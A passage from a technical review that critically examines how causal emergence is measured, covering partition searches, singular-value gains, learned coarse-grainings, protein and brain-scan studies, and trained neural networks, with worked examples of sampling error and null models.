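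Evidence of disagreement is clearer in smaller systems. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed networks of logic gates for which Hoel and colleagues had published the best coarse descriptions. They found a partition with an EI of 1.91 bits in one network, compared with the published 1.84, and one with 3.17 bits in another, compared with 3.00. The published searches had grouped units, so their values were the best only under that restriction. Zhang and colleagues grouped joint states directly. In the first network, their partition merges two joint states that the unit-based description keeps apart, which leaves seven macrostates instead of nine.

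### Two verdicts on the same family of networks

Jansma and Hoel also studied preferential attachment networks, but with a different score, rule for crediting partitions, and search method. They grew five networks of 40 nodes for each value of the attachment exponent α. When α was below 1, most of the contributing partitions were close to the micro-scale. Between 1 and 1.5, the contributions shifted towards the coarsest partitions. The hierarchies were most complex when α was near 1, where Klein and Hoel had found that higher scales were only about to appear.

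Scoring by effectiveness instead of EI is enough to reverse the verdict below 1. The nodes of any tree can be divided into two sides so that every link joins one side to the other. A walker who can follow links in both directions then switches sides at every step, so this partition has an EI and an effectiveness of exactly 1 bit and 1, respectively. For the 150-node path, it lowers EI by 5.24 bits but raises effectiveness from 0.86 to 1. By effectiveness, every tree with at least three nodes has a higher scale, including the trees in which Klein and Hoel found none.

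The crediting rule explains why these hierarchies still look concentrated near the bottom. The finest description is credited with its whole score, which is 0.82 for a 40-node path but only 0.03 for a 40-node star, so no coarse partition of the path can receive a credit of more than 0.18. Klein and Hoel would describe the same path as having no higher scales. Much of the apparent disagreement below 1 therefore arises because the crediting rule treats a good fine description as a contribution, while Klein and Hoel treat it as an absence of emergence.

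The two methods agree at values well above 1. If the hub of a star stays separate, effectiveness depends only on the number of groups. It is 0.41 with four groups, 0.58 with three and 1 with two. The credit for the last merger is therefore 0.42, and for the one before it 0.17, which makes the hierarchy top-heavy.

The two peaks are in different places because the papers measure different things, and a network can gain many bits without having a complex hierarchy. Klein and Hoel's peak, between 1.5 and 3, is in the number of bits gained. Jansma and Hoel's peak, near 1, is in the product of two quantities: how evenly the credit is spread over the levels along a path from fine to coarse, and how much the credits differ between partitions at the same level. A star scores low on the second because its leaves are interchangeable, so partitions with the same number of groups tend to get the same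 credit.

The contribution of the search is harder to isolate, since neither paper reports both scores for the same grown networks. The search probably contributes less than the score and the crediting rule, because those two already account for the main pattern in trees simple enough to work out by hand. If Klein and Hoel's search misses a good partition, the reported gain is too small, whereas if the branching search misses a good fine partition, the coarser ones above it receive too much credit because they are compared with a weaker one.

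The transition matrices may differ too. Klein and Hoel used undirected links, while Jansma and Hoel treated each network as directed. If that means links run only from newer to older nodes, the argument about two sides doesn't apply. The argument about credit still applies, because a path still has a very effective fine description and a star does not.

### Reading a gain from singular values

One response to these problems is to measure causal emergence without choosing a partition. Zhang and colleagues do this with the singular values of the transition matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in a set of perpendicular directions. If some rows are combinations of others, some singular values are 0. The analyst chooses a cutoff, counts the r singular values above it, and computes

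potential gain = (sum of the r largest values) / r − (sum of all the values) / n

The eight-state chain has two singular values of 1 and six of 0. With a cutoff of 0, the potential gain is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, which is a rise in the average singular value, not a number of bits. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the improvement in reversibility that the best coarse-graining could achieve, because the average is 1 when one can infer each state with certainty from the next.

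In practice, matrices almost never have singular values of exactly 0, so the measured gain depends on the cutoff below which values are ignored. In one example, a network with sixteen joint states has four nonzero singular values and a potential gain of 0.75. Adding a little random noise to the matrix makes the zero values slightly positive. With a cutoff of 0.2, chosen at a visible gap in the values, four values still count and the gain is 0.69. With a cutoff of 0, the noise would have removed the gain.

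A visible gap in the singular values can be a misleading guide to where to set the cutoff. The 150-node star has only two nonzero singular values, 12.2 and 0.08. A cutoff of 0 keeps both and gives a potential gain of 6.1. The cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.3 that Zhang and colleagues use elsewhere would keep only the first, which doubles the gain to 12.1. But one value corresponds to one macrostate, and a description with only one macrostate carries no information.

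There may also be no partition that achieves the potential gain. Consider three states with these rows:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The third row is the average of the first two, so one singular value is 0 and the potential gain is 0.32. By their definition, this is "clear" causal emergence. Yet the fine EI is 0.67 bits, and no coarser partition exceeds 0.22, whether its members have equal weights or long-run weights. Coarse-graining also lowers effectiveness. State 3 behaves like a mixture of the other two, but in a partition it must belong entirely to one group.

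Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between singular vectors and the best partition is only approximate. They tested it on simulated networks of 50 nodes in five communities, with all possible links within communities and none between them. The partition found by a greedy search closely matched the singular vectors with the largest singular values, with similarities between 0.8 and 1. This is the easiest possible case because the communities are completely separate. Singular values are a useful, quickly computed measure of redundancy in a matrix, but a positive value doesn't show that a better coarse description exists.

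### Learning the coarse-graining map

Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, take the opposite approach and train a neural network to find the map. Their method works with records of continuous variables, so the analyst doesn't need a transition matrix. It has three parts:

- An encoder transforms the p measured variables into p new ones with an invertible network, which loses no information. It then keeps the first q and discards the rest.
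- A second network predicts the next values of these q macro-variables.
- A decoder fills the discarded positions with random noise and runs the encoder's network backwards to predict the measured variables.

Training minimises the error in predicting the measured variables. This rules out the trivial map that puts every microstate in one macrostate, because that map carries no information about those variables. The analyst repeats the training for different values of q and selects the value with the highest EI per dimension.

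This search is broader than one that groups units, because the encoder can mix all the variables before discarding any. It could in principle find a quantity such as the difference between two units, which a search over groups might not allow. However, the maps are trained to predict the microstates, and EI is used only afterwards to choose among the trained maps, one for each q. A map that predicts the microstates slightly less well but has much higher EI would never be considered.

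The choice of score also affects how many macro-variables are selected. If a system consists of two independent variables that are equally predictable, keeping both gives twice the total EI of keeping one, but the same EI per dimension, which is Zhang and Liu's score. The chosen tolerance for prediction error also matters, because a strict tolerance excludes maps that discard a lot of detail.

### A peak at the mesoscale?

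*A Law of Emergence* makes the boldest claim about scale in this literature: systems with local interactions have the most causal power at an intermediate scale. Its theorem concerns sites on a d-dimensional grid. The analyst divides the grid into blocks ℓ sites wide and describes each block by its average. The theorem gives a lower limit for the EI of a block:

EI per block ≥ ½ × log2(1 + C × s² × ℓ^d)

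Here C is a constant, and s measures how strongly a block's average responds to its own previous value. The factor ℓ^d appears because larger blocks average out more noise. The theorem assumes that s shrinks as blocks grow, on the grounds that influence takes time to cross a large block. If s eventually shrinks fast enough, the product s² × ℓ^d rises and then falls.

Locality alone doesn't guarantee a peak. Suppose each site keeps half of its previous value, adds random noise and ignores all other sites. Then s is 1/2 for blocks of every size, so EI per block keeps rising with block size and never peaks. The intervention sets the whole block at once, so nothing has to travel across it. A peak can also be missing because s falls too quickly. If s falls as e^(−ℓ/ξ) on a two-dimensional grid, the product peaks at ℓ = ξ, so when ξ is one site or less, the individual sites are already the best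 scale. The argument also applies only to the peak of a lower limit on EI, and EI itself could peak elsewhere.

The result also depends on describing blocks by their averages. An analyst could instead represent each block by a single site, as in black-boxing. The other sites would be random under the intervention, and the chosen site would follow the same local rule regardless of block size, so EI per block would be the same at every scale, with no peak.

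Even with averages, the rising half of the curve depends on the choice of interventions. In the theorem, the block average varies by the same amount at every scale. If the analyst set the sites independently instead, the variation in a block's average would shrink by a factor of ℓ^d, as the noise does. The two effects would cancel, leaving only s², which doesn't rise. The eight-state chain's gain in EI disappears in the same way under inherited weights.

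The paper tests the theorem on two simulations, each on a 64-by-64 grid. One is the Ising model of magnetism, in which each site points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. The other has 400 agents that respond to traces left by one another, as ants do. The totals in this table multiply the EI per block by the number of blocks:

| Block width | Number of blocks | Ising, per block (bits) | Ising, total (bits) | Agents, per block (bits) | Agents, total (bits) |
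|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.030 | 121 | 0.630 | 2,580 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.197 | 202 | 0.760 | 778 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.685 | 175 | 0.755 | 193 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.316 | 84 | 0.860 | 55 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.458 | 23 | 0.745 | 12 |
| 32 | 4 | 1.084 | 4 | 0.725 | 3 |

The peak per block in the Ising model is clear, since it exceeds its neighbours by more than six standard errors. The peak for the agents is much less certain, because a width of 8 gives only 0.10 bits more than a width of 2, and each value has a standard error of 0.05.

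Total EI in the Ising model peaks at a block width of 2 instead of 16, and total EI for the agents has no intermediate peak. These totals are rough because they ignore influence between blocks. Still, EI per block is relevant to controlling one block, and an analyst who wants to describe the whole grid would choose a much finer scale from the same data.

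## Measurements on real networks, and gains produced by searching

Searching for a good partition is more complicated in real networks because researchers must decide what the nodes and edges represent, and they don't know in advance whether there is a higher scale to find. They have reported causal emergence in networks from many fields, in the protein networks of nearly two thousand species, and in brain scans.

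### The survey of 84 networks

Klein and Hoel's *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks* covers 84 networks of up to 40,000 nodes, taken from two public databases and sorted into biological, social, informational and technological groups. Nodes included proteins, brain regions, species in food webs, airports, monks in a monastery and nouns in the King James Bible. Edges included chemical interactions, nerve tracts, flights, friendships and shared borders.

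In all these networks, Klein and Hoel rescaled each node's outgoing weights to add up to 1, which turns them into probabilities for a random walker. This discards information about how active each node is, so an airport with one flight a day counts as much as one with a thousand. They acknowledge that EI is evidence about causes only if the edges represent real influence. Otherwise, it describes how a hypothetical walker would move.

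Biological networks had the lowest average effectiveness and technological networks the highest. Klein and Hoel then looked for causal emergence only in these two categories. The full networks were too large to search, so they used snowball samples, which start from a random node and add connected nodes until they reach a set size. They took 20 samples of 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes from each network that was large enough, and ran the greedy search with group members weighted by long-run visits. The biological samples gained significantly more EI than the technological ones, and the difference grew with sample size.

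This result is less surprising than it looks, because a network with low effectiveness has more room to improve, and Klein and Hoel chose the two categories that differed most in effectiveness. The significance test also seems to count every sample separately, although 20 samples from one network are not independent. The networks aren't all independent either; for example, the list includes two versions of the same flight network.

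The bigger problem is that Klein and Hoel did not run a suitable null model. Many networks have a few hubs with far more links than other nodes, and hubs alone can produce a gain in EI, so a suitable null model would shuffle the links but keep each node's number of links. Klein and Hoel write that this "would tend to create networks with minimal or negligible causal emergence", and they infer this from random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. In those graphs, their search found small gains only when the links were so sparse that the graph was split into many small pieces.

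The inference doesn't follow, because such random graphs have no large hubs. The 150-node star is a counterexample. One node has 149 links and every other node has one, so there is only one way to arrange the links without double links or links from a node to itself. Shuffling therefore gives back a star, with its full gain. The same is true of the two-hub trees in the previous section.

Snowball sampling makes this more of a concern. A sample that starts near a hub may consist mostly of the hub and its neighbours, and if those neighbours rarely link to one another, it is almost a star. A star gains 0.86 bits with 50 nodes and 0.95 bits with 200. A category with more hubs would therefore tend to show larger gains that increase with sample size, as Klein and Hoel found. Their data don't show how much of the difference is due to hubs.

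### Protein networks from 1,840 species

Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021) ran a null model of roughly this kind in *Evolution and emergence*. They analysed the protein networks of 1,539 bacteria, 111 archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and 190 eukaryotes (organisms with cell nuclei, such as animals, plants and fungi).

Each node is a protein and each edge is a documented interaction, which generally means that the two proteins can bind. The data don't include interaction strengths, so each of a protein's k partners gets a probability of 1/k. The researchers used the spectral search and again weighted each group member by how often a random walker visits it in the long run. In an undirected network, those visits are proportional to a node's number of links, so the best-connected proteins have the most influence on their group.

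Bacteria had an average effectiveness of 0.77 and eukaryotes 0.72. The gain in EI, divided by log2(n) to allow for network size, was larger in eukaryotes. It also correlated at 0.46 with how much a species' genetic sequence had changed since the root of the tree of life. The main analysis used only species with more than 1,000 citations in the scientific literature, but including the rest didn't change the direction of the results.

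For each species, Klein and colleagues generated ten random networks with a similar distribution of links per protein as a null model. The average gain in these networks was at most 3% of the gain in the original network. This is strong evidence that the gains depend on which proteins interact, not just on how many partners each one has.

However, the researchers used a "soft" null model, which preserves each protein's number of partners only on average. A protein with one partner in the data and many possible partners in the model gets exactly one about 37% of the time, and none equally often. Proteins that share a hub as their only partner are the easiest to group, so a null model that preserved the exact numbers would be a stricter test.

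Klein and colleagues also rewired between 1% and 100% of the edges at random, and the gain shrank as they rewired more. They interpret this as evidence that noise in the data didn't create the gain. That is reasonable for random errors but not for systematic ones. If biologists test one well-known protein against hundreds of others but seldom test those others against one another, the recorded network will contain a star even if the cell's real network doesn't. Rewiring would break up this star as easily as a real one, so the test can't distinguish them. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out biases of this type.

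They also tried alternative edge weights on 50 bacteria and 50 eukaryotes, making each protein favour some partners over others to varying degrees. The gains changed in much the same way in both groups, which supports the comparison between bacteria and eukaryotes but doesn't show that the size of the gain is robust.

They also offer an explanation of why higher scales might evolve. Proteins inside macro-nodes contributed more to the network's resilience, its ability to stay connected as nodes fail, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.33 for ungrouped proteins. Some of this difference probably follows from the way the search groups nodes. In a star network, the search groups the leaves but not the hub. Removing leaves does little damage, while removing the hub disconnects everything, so the grouped nodes would score higher even in a star that had never evolved.

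### Brain scans reduced to a single variable

An analyst can also learn a coarse-graining from recordings rather than from a network. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, extended Zhang and Liu's method by making EI part of the training, while still requiring the coarse model to predict the microstate.

They did this by adding a second network that predicts the present macrostate from the next one, which rewards macro-variables whose past can be inferred from their future. They also gave more weight to rare macrostates, to imitate an intervention that sets every macrostate equally often.

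The data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of 830 participants watching the same film clip. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Yang and colleagues reduced roughly 140,000 signals per person to 100, one for each region in a standard brain atlas. Each micro-unit therefore represents about 1,400 original signals, so even the micro-level description is already coarse. The analysis uses a trained network instead of a transition matrix, so there are no edges. The score is the gain in EI per variable over a model that keeps all 100 variables.

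The gain was highest with a single macro-variable, and the brain's visual regions contributed most to it. In a separate set of 50 people scanned at rest, the gain was highest with seven macro-variables. With 27 macro-variables, the film data showed a loss. Yet for 30 people left out of the training, the 27-variable model's predictions deteriorated more slowly over several time steps than the single-variable model's. Yang and colleagues suggest that the 27-variable model was overfitted. But overfitting usually makes predictions worse for new people, so the result could equally mean that one variable is too few.

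The score itself may favour a small number of variables. Suppose a system has two independent variables, one with 3 bits of EI and the other with 1 bit, for an average of 2 bits per variable. Dropping the weaker variable raises the average to 3, so the method would show a gain of 1 bit even though no variables have been combined. The requirement to predict the microstate limits this effect, but a loose error tolerance would still allow it.

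The film could also explain the gain. The method assumes no unobserved variables, but the film is one, and it affected everyone in the same way. A single variable that follows the film's effect on the visual system could predict the scans well, even for people left out of the training. The gain might then reflect the sequence of scenes more than the brain's own dynamics. Training on one part of the film and testing on another would help separate these explanations.

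Yang and colleagues repeated the training ten times, compared the results with the older method's, and found similar results with other ways of preprocessing the scans. Their main results don't include scrambled recordings, such as ones with each region's signal shifted by a different amount of time, which would preserve each region's rhythm but break the relations between regions.

### How sampling error and selection create a gain

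Suppose a system has four states and, from any of them, moves to each of the four with equal probability. Every row of the transition matrix is the same, so EI is zero for the fine description and for every partition, and there is no causal emergence.

An analyst who doesn't know this observes one transition from each state: 1 to 2, 2 to 1, 3 to 3 and 4 to 3. In the estimated matrix, each state has one successor with probability 1. The average row is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0), so the estimated EI is 1.5 bits and the effectiveness is 0.75. Grouping states 3 and 4 leaves three macrostates, each with a different successor. EI rises to log2(3) = 1.58 bits and effectiveness to 1. These values come entirely from sampling error and from selecting the partition that suits the sample.

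This isn't an unusually unlucky sample. There are 4^4 = 256 possible samples of this kind, all equally likely, and one can check every partition for each:

| Successors in the sample | Samples | Estimated fine EI (bits) | Samples with a gain in EI | Samples with a gain in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two states share one | 144 | 1.5 | 72 | 120 |
| Two pairs each share one | 36 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
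| Three states share one | 48 | 0.81 | 48 | 48 |
| All four share one | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 256 | 1.32 on average | 120 | 204 |

A complete search therefore finds a gain in EI in 47% of samples and a gain in effectiveness in 80%.

These false gains are so common because the analyst chooses the grouping after seeing the data. If the analyst had decided beforehand to group states 3 and 4, only 32 of the 256 samples would show a gain in EI. On average, this grouping would lower the estimated EI from 1.32 to 0.81 bits. Sampling error inflates both estimates, but it inflates the fine-grained one more because the same amount of data is spread over more states.

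For the same reason, too little data can hide a real gain. In the eight-state chain, with one observed transition per state, the estimated fine EI would average about 2.35 bits and the estimate for the best partition would be exactly 1 bit, so the real gain of 0.46 bits would look like a loss of about 1.35 bits. Yang and colleagues warn of a related problem, that their method can identify causal emergence incorrectly if it is not trained enough.

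The protein studies don't estimate transition probabilities from repeated observations, so this exact calculation doesn't apply to them. But the links in any network form some patterns by chance, and a search over partitions can exploit those patterns too.

### The precedent of community detection

Network scientists already know this problem from community detection, which looks for groups of densely linked nodes. The most popular score, modularity, is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the links were random but each node kept its number of links. A random partition scores about 0, and the maximum is 1.

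*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, shows that random graphs can have high modularity. One example has 200 nodes, with a 2% chance of a link between any two. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group will contain about 8 links. But the best partition into seven groups typically has about 36 links in each, which gives a modularity of about 0.49. The graph has no communities, and any particular partition is very unlikely to score so well, but there are so many partitions that one of them usually does. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a network's modularity with that of a random graph.

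Very different partitions can also have high scores. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) considered a network of 20 similar groups with few links between them. Merging two of these groups lowers modularity by at most 0.005. Depending on how the groups connect, there are between 524,288 and about 52 trillion ways to combine them into competing partitions. The best partition is harder to find in more modular networks.

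Good and colleagues found the same problem in real data. In the 482-node metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, high-scoring partitions differed even in their largest groups. Nearly half of the difference between partitions came from the two largest groups in each.

This explains how search algorithms can find different partitions with similar scores, and it means that repeating one algorithm may not reveal the full range. Louvain, a fast method, found partitions whose average link density varied less than half as much as in those found by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is slower and sometimes accepts a worse partition to avoid getting stuck. Good and colleagues recommend particular caution with deterministic algorithms, including spectral ones, which the protein study used, because they return one partition with no indication of the alternatives.

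Modularity and EI measure different properties, so a partition's modularity doesn't show whether it will raise EI. Two separate groups of 50 nodes, each with all possible internal links, have a modularity of 0.5, but treating each group as one node slightly lowers EI, from 1.03 bits to 1. With groups of 90 and 10 nodes, modularity is only 0.02, but grouping them the same way raises EI from 0.50 bits to 1. In Klein and Hoel's simulated networks with two clusters, gains were likewise most likely when the clusters differed in size.

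The problem of rival partitions carries over, at least in cases one can work out by hand, such as the many tied partitions of the eight-state chain. Good and colleagues expected other partition scores to behave similarly to modularity.

### Checks for a causal emergence finding

These problems suggest four checks. The analyst can run the same search on null models, choose a partition on one half of the data and score it on the other, compare the best partitions with one another, and repeat the analysis with other defensible choices. The published studies have done some of this:

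| Study | Same search on null models | Partition tested on separate data | Best partitions compared | Alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Hoel | Only on random graphs not matched to the real networks | No | No | Four sample sizes |
| Klein and colleagues | Yes, with two kinds of null model | No | No | Edge weights, choice of species |
| Yang and colleagues | Not in the main results | Only for prediction error | Only the size of the gain, over ten runs | Number of macro-variables, training method, preprocessing |

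Comparing a network with a null model only tests the effect of the features that the null model removes. Random graphs with the same number of links as the real network show what chance and searching produce, and a degree-preserving model also accounts for hubs. To test whether biologists' choice of experiments created the higher scales, the null model would have to preserve which pairs of proteins they had tested. Ten null networks are too few to establish a small difference in a single species, but a gain that falls by at least 97% in every species is convincing.

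Testing the partition on separate data would reveal the false gain in the four-state example. In a second, equally random sample, the partition chosen on the first would lower the estimated EI by about half a bit on average. Because the fine-scale estimate is inflated, this check could reject real gains unless it uses enough data or corrects for the bias.

A network is harder to split in half than a record of transitions, but some networks have more than one version. Klein and Hoel's collection includes three maps of human protein interactions from different research groups, and a Florida food web in both the wet and dry seasons. An analyst could choose groups on one version and score them on another, using the nodes that both contain. If the gain disappeared, the groups would probably reflect how researchers collected the data, or a pattern specific to one season.

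The greedy search can give a different result each time it runs, so it is easy to collect several of the best partitions and measure how far they agree with the adjusted Rand index. Low agreement is a reason to distrust the particular groups, but not necessarily the gain. Good and colleagues found that the best partitions of the bacterium's network agreed less about the largest groups than those of a random graph with the same number of links per node, even though only the real network was thought to have modular structure.

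Testing other defensible choices can reveal disagreements that no null model would. In a simulated flock of 16 birds, Yang and colleagues found a positive gain in EI per variable but a strongly negative Psi. The two results are compatible because a negative Psi is inconclusive, especially with 64 measured variables that share information. Still, reporting only one of these measures would give a very different impression from reporting only the other.

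Both network studies searched for gains in EI and weighted group members by long-run visits. Neither reports the real networks' gains with equal weights, or with a search that maximises effectiveness instead of EI. Both alternatives are reasonable, and either could change the results, as they did in the small examples discussed earlier.

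## Measurements on trained neural networks

An analyst can read any number inside a trained neural network and set it to any value, which nobody can do with a brain or a cell. This removes many of the practical problems of measuring real networks, but the analyst still has to decide what the basic parts are.

Several parts of a neural network could serve as the units. A neuron is a number that the network computes from other numbers, usually by adding up weighted inputs and applying a simple function to the total. A layer is a set of neurons that the network computes at the same stage. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the design behind most language models. It brings information from earlier tokens (words or parts of words) to the current one. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds its results to.

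In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which of these choices is right. They recommend justifying the choice with theoretical arguments and testing alternatives.

### Where a gain could come from

A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, as Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* Its determinism is therefore 1, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Grouping can raise effectiveness only by removing overlap, unless the analyst's method adds noise.

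Grouping may have little overlap to remove, because different inputs may rarely lead to the same hidden state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) assumes that they never do. If so, the step from input to hidden state already has an effectiveness of 1, and no grouping can increase it.

Binning, which sorts activations into ranges to give a finite number of states, can introduce noise. Suppose a neuron's activation can take twelve values, and each step rearranges these values without merging any. EI is log2(12) = 3.58 bits, the maximum. The analyst sorts the values into four bins of three. From each of the first three bins, one value goes to each of those three bins, while the values in the fourth bin stay there. After binning, the system seems to move at random among the first three bins. The binned EI is 0.81 bits, and merging those three bins raises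 it to 1 bit, a gain that comes entirely from the binning.

Deliberate random sampling also adds noise to language models, which choose each token from a list of likely ones. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose a model alternates between two words for "large" and two words for "small", and chooses almost evenly within each pair. Effectiveness is about 0.5, and grouping the synonyms raises it to 1 by removing noise. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the same word from each pair, so there is no noise, but both words in a pair now lead to the same next word. Effectiveness is still 0.5 and grouping still raises it to 1, but the gain now comes from removing this overlap instead of noise.

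Leaving out variables can also add apparent noise, for example when the analyst records one layer's neurons but ignores other inputs to the next layer.

### Neurons and layers

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel made the earliest detailed attempt to measure EI inside trained networks in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020). To measure EI between two layers, they set each neuron in the first layer to an independent random value and recorded the second layer's response. They then binned the activations and calculated the mutual information between the two layers' joint states.

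They applied this to two kinds of small network. One classified irises from four measurements and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other recognised handwritten digits and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels and used only the digits 0 to 4. In three training runs on each task, EI changed most when the network's errors were falling fastest and was mostly flat once the network began to overfit.

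The size of EI depends on the number of bins. For example, ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU neuron with one input and a weight of 1 copies any positive input. If that input varies evenly between 0 and 1, EI is 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64. For single connections, Mattsson and colleagues found that the number of bins changes the height of the EI curve but not its general shape. Comparisons between weights can therefore still hold when the number of bins changes, but an EI value is hard to interpret without knowing how many bins were used.

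The weight at which a single connection has the highest EI depends on the activation function. It is 1 for ReLU, about 1.31 for tanh and about 2.72 for sigmoid. Larger weights push sigmoid and tanh neurons towards their limits, where different inputs produce almost the same output. During training, EI changed in broadly similar ways with all three functions.

The choice to measure connections separately or jointly matters even more. Suppose a neuron turns on if at least one of its two on/off inputs is on. The EI of both inputs together is 0.81 bits. If the analyst varies both inputs at random and adds up the information each one gives about the output, the total is 0.62 bits. If the analyst instead tests each connection with the other removed, the neuron copies the remaining input, and the total is 2 bits.

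For a neuron that turns on only if both inputs are on, the first two figures are the same. But if one input is removed, this neuron never turns on, so the third figure is 0. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" throughout makes the two neurons identical, so the third figure depends on which state the analyst treats as the absence of a signal.

Mattsson and colleagues use all three quantities. They call the third one sensitivity and define degeneracy as sensitivity minus EI. Their degeneracy is measured in bits, whereas elsewhere in the theory it is a coefficient between 0 and 1. It would be 1.19 bits for the first neuron and −0.81 bits for the second.

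They also measure joint effects by subtracting the second quantity from EI. These effects were larger in the digit networks than in the iris networks. They attribute the difference to the digit task being harder, but the digit networks also had wider layers, which could explain some of it.

Wide layers are hard to measure because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With only two bins per neuron, the digit network's 25 inputs have 33.6 million joint states, more than the ten million random samples used for each EI calculation. Many input states would occur only once, so any joint estimate for this layer would count them as perfectly predictable. Mattsson and colleagues show that the estimate stabilizes for layers of up to six neurons, and they warn that wider layers may need many more samples.

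They measured EI at a single scale without grouping anything, so their results don't show causal emergence. Their measurements illustrate how many decisions an analyst has to make before grouping begins.

### Five hundred neurons and one macro-variable

The Psi criterion doesn't require a transition matrix, so it is easier to use on larger networks. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) applied it to a network that predicts chaotic time series. In this network, 500 neurons with fixed random connections feed into a small trained layer called a bottleneck. The micro-units were the 500 neurons, and the macro-variable was the bottleneck's activity, reduced to three numbers that retain as much of its variation as possible.

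During training, Psi fell and then rose, even though the prediction error fell throughout. Networks with a higher final Psi tended to have learned more compressed representations, and the two components of Psi helped predict how well the networks handled unfamiliar data.

In a follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), Psi reached its minimum by about the tenth pass through the training data and had made half of its recovery by about the fortieth. Psi was negative throughout, even after a correction for information shared by pairs of neurons. A negative Psi is inconclusive, so these results don't establish that the learned representation is causally emergent, although the earlier paper describes it that way. The follow-up interprets only the changes in Psi.

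There is fairly good reason to interpret those changes, because the follow-up includes control networks trained on scrambled or mismatched targets. Psi also fell in these networks but didn't recover. Over all of training, Psi rose by about 115 nats more in the properly trained networks than in the controls (a nat is 1.44 bits). The recovery therefore depends on learning the real sequence, not just on training.

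But 115 nats across 500 neurons is only 0.23 nats per neuron, and the number of neurons is a design choice. If the network had 1,000 neurons carrying similar information, the changes in Psi could be about twice as large. The analyst could also use the ten bottleneck units as micro-units, since the macro-variable is calculated directly from them. Psi would then subtract ten terms instead of 500 and could change sign. Neither paper reports this comparison.

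### Attention heads and experts

A neuron's activation is a single number, while an attention head produces a list of numbers for every token. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, reduced each list to its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They recorded this number for every head while a model generated 100 tokens, and estimated how much information each pair of heads carried jointly over time. They report that heads in the middle layers interact more synergistically than those in the early and late layers.

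The norm measures only the size of a head's output. If a head writes one pattern for "yes" and the exact opposite for "no", the norm is the same in both cases, so by this measure the head would carry no information about the answer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

The norm can also change when the model's computation doesn't. Suppose a head's output alternates between (3, 4) and (5, 0). Both have a norm of 5, so the recorded signal is constant. Doubling the first number and halving the weights applied to it would not change the model's behavior, but the outputs would become (6, 4) and (10, 0). Their norms are about 7.2 and 10, so the recorded signal would now distinguish them.

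The choice of units was only partly tested. The units were attention heads in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which are alternative sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. The pattern across layers was similar, which Riedl and Rosas cite as evidence that the finding holds at different levels of detail. This evidence is limited because no model was measured with both kinds of unit, so the comparison changes the model and the unit together. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues left the ordinary neuron layers, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters, for future work.

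The scoring also matters. Each head's score was the difference between its synergy rank and its redundancy rank. These scores always add up to 0 across the network, so unless every head has the same rank on both lists, some heads will count as synergistic, however little synergy there is. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar analysis of pairs of heads but subtracts the values themselves rather than their ranks, so every head in a network could turn out to be mainly redundant.

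Experiments that intervene on attention heads can avoid reducing each head to a norm. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examines ten heads in GPT-2 on a task that involves working out which of two people a sentence refers to. It scores all 1,024 subsets of these heads by their effect on the task. Three heads had almost no effect when tested individually but contributed noticeably in pairs. This is strong evidence that testing heads individually can miss joint effects. But the method is practical only for a few heads, because even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which form about 2 × 10^43 subsets.

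### Directions in the residual stream

An analyst could treat each number in the residual stream as a micro-unit, but these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Each component reads from the stream by taking weighted sums and writes to it by adding a list of numbers. An engineer can rotate everything written to the stream and apply the opposite rotation wherever a component reads from it. The components then receive exactly the same signals as before, so the model computes the same thing, but every number in the stream may be different. (Transformers also rescale the stream between layers, but the engineer can first move the parts of this step that depend on the axes into neighbouring weights.)

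A rotation can reverse the sign of Psi. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Whether their signs match persists from one step to the next, and everything else is random. Let the macro-variable V be whether the signs match. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives these coordinates:

| V | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Signs match | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1.41, 0) or (−1.41, 0) |
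| Signs differ | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) or (0, 1.41) |

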